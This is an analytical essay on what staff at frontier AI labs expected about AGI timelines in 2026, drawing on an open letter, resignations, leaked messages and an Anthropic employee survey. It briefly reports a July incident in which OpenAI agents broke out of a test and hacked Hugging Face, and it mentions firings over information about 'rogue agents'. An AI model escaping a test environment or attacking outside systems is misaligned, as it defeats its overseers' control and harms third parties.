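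All these surveys come from Anthropic, so their results may not apply to other companies. *My picture of the present in AI*, an outside assessment, guesses that AI speeds up engineering more at Anthropic than at OpenAI, and substantially more at OpenAI than at Google DeepMind. If that is right, engineers at the three companies could answer the same question honestly and give very different figures. Engineers at Google DeepMind would also see less in their daily work to make them expect AGI soon.

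## 2026: resignations, open letters and leaked messages

Until the summer of 2026, lab employees who spoke publicly about AGI mostly did so individually. In July more than a thousand of them signed a joint statement, and in September a resignation at Anthropic led colleagues to describe what staff say to one another in private. Much of this followed a July incident in which OpenAI agents broke out of a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

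### Pacing the Frontier

The statement, "Pacing the Frontier", came out on 28 July. Its signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, organised the statement, according to the technology site Notebookcheck. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it as companies after it was published.

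In the version reproduced by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, the one sentence about timelines states that the leading AI companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". The wording is cautious and gives no year. It also describes what the companies believe, so an employee could sign while thinking their employer was wrong.

People with very different forecasts had reason to support the request. Suppose that developing the tools costs one unit of effort, and that having them ready would save 50 units if AI research were automated in the next few years. Someone who gives that a probability *p* should want the tools if

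50*p* > 1

which means any probability above 2%. The signers included Alex Irpan of Google, whose median forecast in 2024 was still 2045, and Julian Schrittwieser of Anthropic, who expected much faster progress. Irpan may have changed his mind since 2024, but he would not have needed to in order to sign.

*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) is a GitHub copy of the list and its public comments as they stood on the first day, when the list had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous.

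| Employer | Signatories on 28 July | Share of signatories | Public comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% | 22 |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% | 15 |
| Google | 191 | 17% | 16 |
| Meta | 62 | 5% | 14 |
| All others | 18 | 2% | 3 |

The total kept rising. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* gave 1,224 a day later, and the blogger Simon Willison later gave 1,324.

The 533 signatories at Anthropic were roughly a tenth of its workforce, and the 330 at OpenAI were probably 7% of its staff or less. At most 18 signatories worked at xAI, since that was the total for all companies outside the top four.

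Most employees therefore did not sign on the first day, and it is hard to tell why. Some may have thought AGI was far off. Others may have disliked the idea of government involvement, been too busy, or never seen the letter.

Nearly a quarter of the signers withheld their names, even though, according to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had also signed. If so many people preferred anonymity when their own leaders agreed with them, an employee who disagreed with those leaders might have been even more reluctant to speak under their own name.

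### Dates in the comments

Seventy signers left public comments. Meta signers commented at a far higher rate than Anthropic signers, with 14 comments from 62 signers against 22 from 533, so the comments are even less typical of lab staff than the signatures.

The boldest statement about how close AGI is came from an executive. Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI, wrote that frontier labs were "very close" to AI that could exceed even the best people on almost every metric of intelligence. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, an operations manager at Anthropic, thought that language models were already smarter than people on many metrics but "nowhere close to all" of them. The two may have had different metrics in mind, but Zhao's comment alone does not represent the views of the workforce.

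Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research at Meta, was more careful than Zhao. She said many researchers thought recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI with little human help, was plausible within the next few years. She added that nobody knew if or when deliberate pacing would become necessary.

Only three of the 70 comments gave a timeline in years for an AI milestone, and all three came from people below executive level.

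- Michael Tontchev, who leads work on a platform for safety tests at Meta, wrote that superhuman AI was likely to arrive "within 3-10 years".
- Jason Wolfe, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, wrote that many experts considered an intelligence explosion plausible within two years.
- An anonymous Anthropic employee wrote that the debate inside the companies was whether AI would be advancing itself beyond human control "in two years or four".

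Tontchev's comment is the most useful of the three because he gave his own view. If "likely" means a probability above 50%, his median forecast is no later than July 2036. Wolfe cited other people and gave no probability.

The anonymous comment would be the most important if it were accurate. It would mean that staff were arguing over whether a step well beyond AGI would come in 2028 or 2030, and that hardly anyone expected a longer wait. That range of opinion is far narrower than the one Helen Toner described in 2024. But the writer did not explain how they knew what people at other companies were debating. Tontchev's range extends six years past 2030, so the debate was evidently wider at Meta.

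Some other signatories gave no date in their comments but had presumably moved their forecasts earlier, because progress had surprised them. Max Kaufmann of Anthropic wrote that things were going a lot faster than he had thought even a year earlier. At Google, Matthew Rahtz had tested AI capabilities for three years and was still shocked by the recent pace, and Stephanie Chan was surprised every few months no matter how often she revised her predictions. No one commented that progress had been slower than expected, though people who thought so would have had less reason to sign.

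Two people at Anthropic described the automation of their own work. Alex Cloud had written his own code a year before, with suggestions from Claude. By July he no longer wrote code, and Claude ran experiments on his instructions. He expected the trend to continue, possibly until AI development involved almost no human input. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the first stage of model training, wrote that the models did more of the work every month. He was not sure "if or where it tops out" and gave no forecast.

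### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, one of the 533 signatories from Anthropic, had spent three years on pre-training research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He announced his resignation on X on 8 September. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that this was not a marketing stunt. He added that executives and senior researchers softened their language for the press, but that he had heard the same people express fear in private.

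TheWrap (2026) carried much of the thread. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while staff at Anthropic understood the stakes well but were locked in a race because they believed nobody else would act responsibly.

This comparison weakens his main claim. If many people at OpenAI had not absorbed the stakes, "the people building AI" who think extinction is possible by 2030 cannot include everyone who builds it. He may have meant senior researchers, or most of his colleagues at Anthropic. He did not say how many people he meant or what probability they gave.

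*‘Gambling with our lives’*, a CNN story published by the Boston station WHDH, described Coxon as a 27-year-old and "relatively junior" researcher, which makes him closer to ordinary staff than most of the people who have spoken publicly. The political scientist Ian Bremmer replied that he was surprised Coxon could be so definite after "six weeks on the job", according to Osterhout's *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (2026). Coxon had worked in the field for three years, so the remark makes sense only if it was about his time at Anthropic. He had signed the July letter as an Anthropic employee exactly six weeks before he resigned, so he had been there at least that long. If he had not been there much longer, his account of OpenAI is based on far more experience than his account of Anthropic.

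Two senior colleagues who were staying at the company supported him within hours. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, wrote that he and others really did believe AI could kill all humans. He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade, which CNN misreported as under 10%. He thought the risk from existing models was low, but worried that recursive self-improvement could produce superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

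Samuel Marks, who leads research at Anthropic on overseeing AI systems, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believed their technology could cause extinction or something similarly bad, and that this could happen in the next few years. He added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

If Marks is right about seniority, the public record makes ordinary staff look more worried than they are, because so much of it comes from team leaders like him and Hubinger. But his remark was about concern, not timelines, so junior staff could expect superintelligence just as soon and be more confident that it will go well. He also gave no source for the pattern.

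| Speaker | What might happen | By when | Whose view | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous, Anthropic | AI advances itself beyond human control | 2028 or 2030 | staff at the labs | akrolsmir |
| Jason Wolfe, OpenAI | an intelligence explosion, called plausible | 2028 | "many experts" | akrolsmir |
| Michael Tontchev, Meta | superhuman AI, called likely | 2029 to 2036 | his own | akrolsmir |
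| Jacob Coxon, leaving Anthropic | AI kills everyone | end of the decade | people who build AI | TheWrap |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | AI kills everyone, more than 10% | 2036 | his own | TheWrap |
| Samuel Marks, Anthropic | extinction or a similar outcome | the next few years | AI developers, and apparently his own | TheWrap |

### From a risk estimate to a timeline

Three of these six statements are about extinction, not about when AI will reach a given level of ability. A risk estimate contains some information about a person's timeline, but less than it seems to.

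Hubinger's case is the clearest because he explained that superintelligence was the danger he had in mind. It can't kill anyone before it exists. So the chance that it kills everyone within ten years is the chance that it arrives in that time, multiplied by the chance that it then kills everyone before the ten years are over:

P(extinction within 10 years) = P(arrival within 10 years) × P(extinction within 10 years, given arrival)

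The last factor can't be greater than 1. If the left-hand side is above 10%, the chance of arrival within ten years must therefore be above 10% as well. Beyond that, everything depends on how dangerous the person thinks superintelligence would be. These are the possibilities for someone whose risk estimate is exactly 10%:

| Chance that superintelligence, if it arrives in time, kills everyone within the ten years | Implied chance that it arrives within ten years |
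|---|---|
| 100% | 10% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 12.5% | 80% |

The person's median forecast for superintelligence falls within the decade only in the last two rows. Someone very pessimistic about controlling superintelligence can reach a 10% risk while thinking it will probably take much longer than ten years to arrive, but someone fairly optimistic about control must expect it soon to reach the same figure. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. That sounds closer to the pessimistic rows at the top of the table, so his estimate is compatible with a median in the 2040s. He may still expect superintelligence much earlier, and other evidence might show that he does.

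Anyone who gives superintelligence more than a 10% chance of arriving by 2036 should give AGI at least the same chance. This is a low threshold, since even the published researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, who are often cited as the group with long timelines, gave AGI more than a 10% chance by that date.

Risk estimates without a deadline imply even less about timelines. Coxon later said that humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI on its current path. This implies that he thinks AI capable of taking control will probably exist at some point, but not when he expects it. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) misleadingly compares Hubinger's figure to a similar one from AI Impacts' 2022 survey, in which the typical respondent gave a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly severe outcome from losing control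 of AI. The survey question had no ten-year limit, so a respondent could have spread the 10% over a century. In that case, Hubinger is far more worried about the next ten years than that respondent was.

The inference also fails when a person fears a disaster that doesn't require AGI. Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote on 11 September that he was worried AI would kill everyone through near-term risks, long-term risks or both. A near-term risk could be a pathogen that someone designs with help from an AI well short of AGI, so his worry doesn't show when he expects AGI.

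### Messages inside the companies

New York Times reporters viewed messages about Coxon's resignation from an Anthropic company chat. "It's what we've all been saying", one employee wrote, and another thought it was good that he had taken "the group chat public". The Straits Times reprinted their article as *Inside the snowballing conversations at AI companies about a doomsday*.

Nobody wrote these messages for the public, so they are good evidence that Coxon did not invent the private conversations he described. It is hard to judge from them how common his views were. The "all" in "what we've all been saying" may mean only the members of one chat. Whoever showed the messages to a reporter probably chose them, and a colleague who thought Coxon was exaggerating might have kept quiet. The quoted messages also give no dates. Coxon had written about recklessness and racing as well as the end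 of the decade, and the phrase could refer to any of these.

The reporters also spoke to a dozen employees at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Nine said that staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had met after the Hugging Face hack to discuss what to do, and six said that some workers were urging top executives to pause development. These numbers count the people who confirmed each account, so they cannot be used to estimate the share of staff who wanted a pause. The article does not include any employee's forecast for AGI.

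People who knew the industry offered two explanations for the sudden openness. Roy Bahat, who runs the investment firm Bloomberg Beta, said that sober researchers who had prided themselves on being even-handed now sounded terrified, which would mean their beliefs had changed. Connor Leahy, the US director of the campaign group ControlAI, thought that people had long held these fears but kept quiet to avoid seeming alarmist. If he is right, staff opinion may have changed much less in 2026 than public statements did.

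The comments on the July letter partly support Bahat, since Kaufmann, Rahtz and Chan all said the pace of progress had surprised them. But Bahat and Leahy could both be right about different people. If Leahy is right, posts on X may be a skewed measure of staff opinion, because employees who are not alarmed may feel pressure to keep quiet once alarm becomes normal.

### Testimony on film and at City Hall

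Palisade Research's filmed interviews with current and former lab staff became public at the end of September. Almost half of the July letter's signers worked at Anthropic, but only one of the 12 people in the released videos had ever worked there, SMARTmania reported. He was Jeffrey Ladish, who had left because he thought AI development needed real government oversight.

A Reuters report, published by The Jerusalem Post as *AI researchers say companies rush self-improving systems, ignoring potentially disastrous risks* (2026), quoted several of the others. Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, an alignment engineer at OpenAI, described the labs as racing one another "kind of blindfolded". He said nobody knew whether the result would be a cure for cancer, the loss of every job or perhaps everyone's death. Geoffrey Irving said that the risk was "ramping up pretty fast". Neither remark includes a date,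 and Ceron Uribe's expresses uncertainty about the outcome rather than its timing.

Neel Nanda called his own estimate of at least a 10% chance of extinction "ridiculously high". In AI Impacts' latest survey of AI researchers, 1,489 people answered a question about extinction or permanent and severe disempowerment, and the median answer was also 10%. Lab staff may differ from other researchers more in how soon they expect AI to become dangerous than in how dangerous they think it is.

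The participants said that their fears were sincere, not marketing. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her anyway, because a lab pays her. Talk of imminent superintelligence may raise the value of a company that is about to sell shares, as both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to do. But a slowdown could cost their employees a lot of money, and many of those who spoke up were asking for one.

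On 5 October Coxon repeated his warnings at a New York City Council hearing. Daniel Kokotajlo and Alex Turner also testified. Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, had discussed his departure in August on Cognitive Revolution's *AI in the AM* (2026). He told the council that the country was racing to build its own adversary, "misaligned AI", according to Dugan's *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*.

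Julie Menin, the speaker of the New York City Council, asked company representatives to estimate the risk of catastrophe. Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy development and operations, replied that she didn't know, and that it didn't matter whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20% because none of these was acceptable. Menin called the answer "flippant at best", according to KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). Dwyer was speaking for her employer, so her answer doesn't show what she or her colleagues personally expect.

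The hearing also covered how safe it is for staff to speak. Dugan writes that OpenAI had fired researchers for allegedly sharing information about rogue agents. Dwyer said she had not been involved and did not know whether that was the reason, but that the company had strong policies against retaliation. Employees who had read about the firings may still have decided to say nothing.

### Staff who were less alarmed

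Some of the clearest disagreement came from signers of the July letter. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not believe the pace of AI development was dangerous yet, though he thought faster AI research over the next couple of years could make it so. Danny Sawyer, a senior research scientist at Google, warned that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and could do more harm than good. He signed because he preferred a plan researched in advance to one improvised in a crisis.

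Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, thought the most likely outcomes were good. An anonymous colleague wrote that people had exaggerated the advanced security capabilities of frontier models, but feared that even moderately capable ones could attack hospitals and schools. At OpenAI, Joshua Achiam hoped any new controls would not be excessive, and Dylan Moore wanted the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advanced.

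They all disagreed about the danger or the remedy, but none wrote that AGI was decades away. It is hard to find serving lab employees who argued this publicly in the summer and autumn of 2026. Few may still have believed it, given how quickly the models had improved, but those who did also had fewer occasions to say so. The organisers of the July letter collected signatures from people who wanted the power to slow AI down, and nobody circulated a letter for employees who thought AGI was a long way off.

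## August 2026: Anthropic's survey of 1,334 employees

In June 2026 Will Depue, who had left OpenAI, publicly asked the labs to publish their internal polls. Jack Clark of Anthropic replied that he was running some. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), published on 16 October, compared what 1,334 Anthropic employees and 10,980 US adults expected AI to be able to do by 2030.

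It is unclear whether Clark had this poll in mind. It covered every department and reached ten times as many people as Anthropic's 2025 study of 132 engineers and researchers, and more than eighty times as many as its survey of 16 employees about Opus 4.6. But it gives no date for AGI, so readers can only infer one from answers to other questions.

### The two samples

Anthropic polled its staff between 9 and 12 August. The polling company Morning Consult asked the public mostly the same questions between 11 and 23 August, according to Park's Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026).

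Respondents first predicted when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional. The tasks ranged from routine email to a Nobel-level scientific discovery. Only technical feasibility counted, so someone who expected companies to adopt AI slowly could still give an early date. Other questions covered how widely AI would spread, how much it would do on its own, how much time it would save and how easily people who lost their jobs would find new ones.

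The two sets of answers are not quite comparable. Morning Consult used an online panel that people choose to join, and weighted the answers to match the US adult population. Anthropic did not weight its staff's answers. Depending on the question, 12% to 21% of the public answered "don't know", and the researchers left those replies out of the percentages. Including them would lower the share of US adults who expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 from the published 39% to between 31% and 34%. Staff could skip a question but could not answer "don't know", so some without a firm opinion may have picked a date anyway.

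### Agreement about the present

The main results come from Sacher and colleagues and from TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030*, an Italian news article on the report.

| Question | Anthropic staff | US public |
|---|---|---|
| AI can already design, carry out and publish a scientific study like a professional | about 25% | about 25% |
| AI will be able to do research on its own by 2027 | about 90% | 38% |
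| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% | 39% |
| AI will never be able to do a given task | at most 2% | 19% to 40%, depending on the task |
| Average share of one's own working hours that AI could do by 2030 | 75% | 28% of workers' hours |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of one's own current work by 2030 | more than half | 5% of workers |

The staff and the public roughly agreed about what AI could do in August 2026, at least on the harder tasks, but disagreed about what it would be able to do next. The clearest example is carrying out a scientific study. A quarter of the staff thought AI could already do this, and about nine in ten thought it would be able to by 2027. If "by 2027" included the whole of that year, around 65% of the staff expected AI to gain this ability within 17 months, compared with only about 13% of the public. Outsiders will be able to check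 this staff forecast sooner than the others, although they may disagree about how good the study has to be.

Part of the gap between staff and the public is about whether AI will ever manage these tasks, not when. If the Nobel-level discovery was the task on which 40% of the public answered "never", then nearly two-thirds of the other 60% expected it by 2030. Among people who thought AI would eventually make such a discovery, the gap would be about 28 percentage points instead of 52.

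TecnoAndroid argues that if privileged access to models explained the staff's views, the two groups should also have disagreed about what AI could already do. This is a fair point against the idea that Anthropic employees know of secret capabilities. But working at a lab may teach people more about the speed of progress than about its current level. An employee who has used five successive models, some of them before release, has seen a trend that an occasional user has not. The two groups could also have reached the same 25% for different reasons, since many of the public had presumably never seen AI attempt a scientific study.

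### How much of the gap comes from working at a lab

IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查*, a Chinese report based on a Business Insider article, lists some ordinary reasons for the gap. Anthropic employees have larger budgets for AI tools and often try unreleased models, while a larger share of the wider workforce does manual or service work. Americans in repair, production and transport jobs expected AI to take over the smallest share of their work.

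The survey allows a rough check on these explanations. US workers in computing, engineering and science expected AI to be able to do 33% of their work by 2030, TecnoAndroid reports, and those among them who used AI regularly expected 40%. The average was 28% for all US workers and 75% for Anthropic staff. Doing technical work and using AI regularly therefore account for 12 of the 47 points between those two averages, or about a quarter of the gap. The rest must have other causes, such as heavier use, better models, company culture or the kind of person who applies to work at Anthropic.

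People interested enough in AI to seek out a quiz about it seem to expect a lot from it, wherever they work. In September the Anthropic Institute, the company's research arm, put a shorter version of the questions on its website as a quiz, and 23,075 visitors from 146 countries completed it within 48 hours. The researchers used an economic model to calculate the growth in US output that each person's answers implied for 2030. The median was 5.4% for US adults, 12.5% for the visitors and 17.1% for Anthropic staff. The visitors were thus about 60% of the way from the public to the staff, although presumably very few of them worked at Anthropic.

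The growth figures are implied by respondents' answers to other questions, and nobody in the survey forecast them directly. An employee whose answers implied 17.1% might have thought that number absurd, since the US economy had grown by only 2.2% the year before. Park writes that the report's appendix attributes the largest part of the growth gap to beliefs about how much time AI saves. Among staff, 59% said that a task well suited to AI took them a quarter of the usual time or less, against 26% of US adults who use AI at work. METR's experiment with software developers showed how badly people can misjudge such savings, so the 17.1% is weaker evidence about the future than the answers on capabilities.

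### A company that expects to keep hiring

NDTV reports that 95% of the staff surveyed expected Anthropic to have more employees within a year. This seems to contradict the survey's other results, because it is odd to expect the company to need more people if AI will soon be able to do most of the staff's work.

Much of the conflict disappears because the two questions covered different periods. The question about hiring ended in August 2027, while the question about employees' own work was about 2030. Anthropic had also tripled in size in a year, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*, so employees answering the hiring question only had to assume that this growth would not stop abruptly.

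Automation and hiring can also rise together for a while if the amount of work grows fast enough. Staff estimated what share of the work of building a frontier model AI did at the time and would do later. The median answers were 51% in August 2026, 80% by the end of 2027 and 95% in 2030. On these figures the human share falls from 49% to 20% by the end of 2027. The number of people needed stays the same if the total amount of work grows by a factor of

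0.49 / 0.20 ≈ 2.5

and it rises if the work grows faster than that. Anthropic had recently managed such growth, since its workforce tripled even as AI took on more of the work. By 2030, when the human share is down to 5%, the work would have to grow almost tenfold from its 2026 level to keep the same number of people busy. An employee could reasonably expect that to happen, but it is a much bolder assumption.

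Anthropic's employment records show that the proportion of junior employees among new technical hires fell from 27% to 9% between early 2025 and mid-2026. In April 2026, about a third of machine-learning managers said they were hiring less because of AI. Technical hiring still grew in absolute terms. Sales, finance and recruitment grew faster, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*, and technical staff fell from 61% to 56% of the workforce in a year. TechRadar's *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older* reports that Anthropic hired fewer people per dollar of revenue than an earlier generation of large technology companies.

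IT之家 reports that most staff expected US unemployment to exceed 12% in 2030, compared with 4.2% at the time of the report. Most US workers expected it to be around 8% or lower. People who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and this link was about equally strong in both groups.

Anyone who thought that AI would be able to replace most of Anthropic's staff by the summer of 2027, and that the company would act on this at once, should have expected headcount to fall. Based on the hiring answers, at most 5% of respondents could have held both beliefs. Many more may have thought AI would be able to replace most staff but expected the company to keep hiring anyway.

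### From a Nobel-level discovery to AGI

The 91% is not necessarily the share of staff who expect AGI by 2030. A machine that can do what Nobel laureates do sounds at least as capable as most people, but the question leaves open whether AI has to make the discovery alone, and whether it has to do so once or regularly.

Clark had used the looser reading. In a lecture at Oxford in May 2026, he said that AI working with people could make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize within 12 months, according to Mediafax's *Risc existențial. Anthropic avertizează că inteligența artificială ar putea depăși oamenii*. If any kind of help counts, AI arguably did this long ago. Two Google DeepMind researchers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the structure of proteins. Staff who answered "by 2030" probably meant something more independent, or most of them would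 have said that AI could do it already.

A single discovery also requires much less than general ability. Suppose a lab sets AI to work on many open problems, and each attempt has a chance *q* of producing a Nobel-level result. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

With 10,000 attempts, this reaches 50% when *q* is 0.007%. An AI system that fails 9,999 times out of 10,000 could satisfy someone who reads the question as "at least once". That person would not call the system AGI on this evidence and might not trust it to do a bookkeeper's job.

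Even an employee who reads the question strictly can say yes and still have a median forecast for AGI after 2030. Suppose she thinks there is a 60% chance that AI will be able to make Nobel-level discoveries by then. Suppose she also thinks that, if it can, there is a 60% chance that it will match people at most other intellectual work too, and that AGI won't arrive without the first ability. Her probability of AGI by 2030 is

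0.6 × 0.6 = 36%

She is still part of the 91%. The answers about the other tasks do not close this gap. TecnoAndroid reports that 96% of staff expected AI to manage at least seven of the eight tasks by 2030, but eight tasks are a small sample of what people do with their minds.

### Better clues to an AGI date

The questions about respondents' own jobs are more useful. Anthropic's employees include lawyers, salespeople, recruiters and accountants as well as researchers, so their jobs cover a fair range of desk work. More than half of respondents thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by 2030. If AI could do that in all of these jobs, it would come close to the loosest definition of AGI, which requires AI to match people in most intellectual work, but it would fall short of Alex Irpan's standard of 95% of economically valuable work.

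There are two reasons not to go further. First, each respondent was judging only their own job, and an engineer who expects AI to do 90% of her work may think it will do far less of a diplomat's or a teacher's. Second, the remaining 20% may be the hard part of the job. An employee who handed all her drafting, coding and scheduling to AI but still made the decisions could reasonably deny that AI had matched her.

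The answers suggest that many respondents expected something near AGI, loosely defined, by about 2030, but they don't establish what percentage of staff expected this or a median year for its arrival. An employee who said that AI could do 80% of her work by 2030 may expect it to reach that point in 2027 or only shortly before 2030.

The estimates about building frontier models say more about AI R&D automation, which many researchers see as the route to AGI. If AI does a share *s* of the work and its part takes no time, the remaining people get through the whole job 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast as they would alone. Redwood Research's formula for the effect of faster staff on AI progress, which allows for the limited supply of computing power, then gives the following:

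| Date | AI's share of the work, median staff answer | Resulting speed-up of staff | Implied pace of AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | 51% | 2× | 1.3× |
| End of 2027 | 80% | 5× | 1.9× |
| 2030 | 95% | 20× | 3.8× |

The calculation is crude because AI's part does take time, people have to check it, and the exponent in Redwood's formula is uncertain. Still, it suggests that if the median employee is right, progress in 2030 would be nearly four times as fast as it would be without AI, a large acceleration but not an explosion, and people would still do a twentieth of the work. If that last twentieth disappeared soon afterwards, progress should be much faster in the early 2030s.

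The first row also casts doubt on some of the company's other staff polls. By the same reasoning, the twelvefold productivity gain in the later Slack polls would mean that AI was doing 92% of the respondents' work. In August, the median answer for the work of building a frontier model was 51%. The Slack users may have been unusually enthusiastic, and they had a newer model, but a difference this large suggests that they were also counting work they would never have done without AI.

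### The employees who did not answer

Most Anthropic employees did not take part in the survey. *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) reports that the company had about 3,000 employees in December 2025. It had 5,300 on 30 September 2026. If the workforce grew steadily between those dates, it numbered about 4,900 in mid-August, and the 1,334 respondents were about 27% of it.

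If all 1,334 answered the Nobel question, 91% is about 1,214 people. The share of the whole workforce who would have said yes is

(1,214 + 3,566*r*) / 4,900

where *r* is the share of the missing employees who would have said yes.

| Missing employees who would have said yes | Share of the whole workforce |
|---|---|
| none | 25% |
| 39%, the same as the US public | 53% |
| 60% | 68% |
| 91%, the same as the respondents | 91% |
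| all | 98% |

On the arithmetic alone, the true share could therefore have been anywhere from 25% to 98%. By comparison, a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of less than two percentage points either way. Using the larger September headcount of 5,300 widens the range only slightly, to between 23% and 98%.

Both ends of the range are very unlikely. For the share to be 25%, all 3,566 employees who did not respond would have had to disagree with nine-tenths of those who did. The second row is more informative. Even if the employees who did not respond were no more optimistic than the average American, a slim majority of the workforce expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. People who chose to work at Anthropic are unlikely to be more sceptical than the average American.

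One weakness in the calculation is that staff could skip questions. Only 1,093 answered everything the researchers needed for the economic model. If only 1,093 answered the Nobel question, about 995 people said yes, and the guaranteed minimum drops to 20%. The second row becomes 51%, still a narrow majority.

The poll ran from a Sunday to a Wednesday in August, so some employees probably missed it because they were on holiday or busy. Those reasons have little to do with their views on AI, which makes a large bias somewhat less likely. But others may have ignored the poll because the subject bored them, and they could well expect less from AI than the respondents did.

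The mix of departments among respondents has a limited effect on the result. Technical staff made up about 56% of the workforce, but they may have been more likely to answer. In an extreme case, they would be 75% of respondents, and all of the 120 or so people who did not say yes would work in non-technical jobs. Even then, 64% of non-technical respondents would have said yes, and weighting the two groups to match the workforce would lower the overall result from 91% to about 84%.

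### Who else would give these answers

These results come from one unusual company. Anthropic officially forecast Nobel-level AI by early 2027, so people who found the idea ridiculous had a reason not to apply. At least 1,900 of its roughly 4,900 employees had joined since the previous December. These newer employees' answers may reflect what attracted them to the company more than anything they had seen inside it. Conjecture's 2023 survey faced the same objection.

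People outside the company share some of these expectations. Anthropic surveyed about 9,700 Claude users, and more than a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year, according to The New Indian Express' *Over 35% of AI users expect the technology to handle most*. These users don't work at a lab, but they chose to use Claude and to answer the survey. Among the general public, the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39% to 44% when Morning Consult repeated its survey with 7,613 adults between 17 and 24 September. OpenAI had announced its Millennium Prize proof a few days before, which may have contributed to the rise.

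TecnoAndroid points to Anthropic's commercial interest, which was stronger than usual because the company was preparing to sell shares. According to the article, the 91% measures conviction and a strong cultural consensus, not the accuracy of the forecast. That is right, but a survey of beliefs is supposed to measure conviction. It is harder to know whether the staff said what they really thought.

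Some of the answers are unlikely to reassure customers or politicians, such as the finding that most employees expect unemployment above 12%. The report states several times that the answers are not company plans or official forecasts. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist and a co-author of the report, told Business Insider that the company published the research because it was about a year and a half ahead of the wider economy in using AI, so changes inside it might show what was coming elsewhere. That is a better reason to study how its employees work today than to trust their forecasts for 2030, because people can adopt a technology early and still be wrong about how fast it will improve.

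The decision to publish is harder to defend against the charge of self-interest, because outsiders see only the polls that Anthropic releases, and Clark said in June that he was running several. If the company announced the questions and publication date before each poll, readers would know that its decision to publish didn't depend on the answers.

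## Why systematic surveys are rare, and what outside researchers have managed

If outsiders could survey a company's staff themselves, they would not have to rely on the polls it chooses to release. But nobody seems to have published a survey asking a representative sample of employees at even one frontier lab when they expect AGI. Some of the obstacles are well documented, and others are inferred from the labs' circumstances.

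### Finding employees who are free to answer

A representative survey normally starts from a list of everyone in the group, so that researchers can pick people at random. Frontier labs don't publish staff lists. The nearest public substitute is the author list of a technical report, which soon goes out of date. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 names more than 200 people, including Steven Adler, Miles Brundage, Daniel Kokotajlo, Jan Leike and Richard Ngo. All five had left the company by the end of 2024.

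A recent survey on the economic effects of AI shows how hard it is to find respondents. Its organisers wanted about 50 people from the AI industry. They collected names from papers, model documentation, LinkedIn and a database of start-ups, but could not find enough contacts at every company to fill their quotas. They drew up about 2,200 invitations, including some duplicates, and got 27 respondents from the industry, between 1% and 2% of those invited. The survey covered AI companies in general, so the response rate at frontier labs may have been higher or lower.

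Many employees also need permission to speak. The organisers of a series of public discussions about AI invited people from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and several other groups. Most were very interested, but many checked with their employers and said they would not get approval to share their views publicly. This is direct evidence that employers' rules exclude willing participants, though only from speaking in public. An anonymous questionnaire might not need approval, but an employee who is unsure can ignore it.

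Confidentiality duties make it harder for employees to explain a forecast than to give one. An employee can say "2029" without revealing anything confidential, but an honest explanation may involve a training run that the company has kept secret. Labs do treat such material as sensitive, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's investigation showed. This may stop employees from answering surveys, though that is only an inference. A questionnaire that asks for probabilities without reasons would largely avoid the problem.

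### OpenAI's exit agreements

The best-documented obstacle was OpenAI's exit agreement, whose terms the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in May 2024 in a report quoted by Willison (2024). It banned former employees from ever criticising OpenAI, and even from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the terms, could lose all the equity they had already earned, which was probably worth millions of dollars.

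With so much at stake, even a small risk could outweigh any reason to answer a survey. Suppose a former employee had $2 million in equity and saw a 1% chance that OpenAI would treat an answer as criticism. The expected loss would be

0.01 × $2,000,000 = $20,000

Surveys about AGI often ask about the risk of catastrophe as well as when AGI will arrive. A high estimate of that risk could look like criticism of a company that builds the technology, though a forecast of the date alone hardly would.

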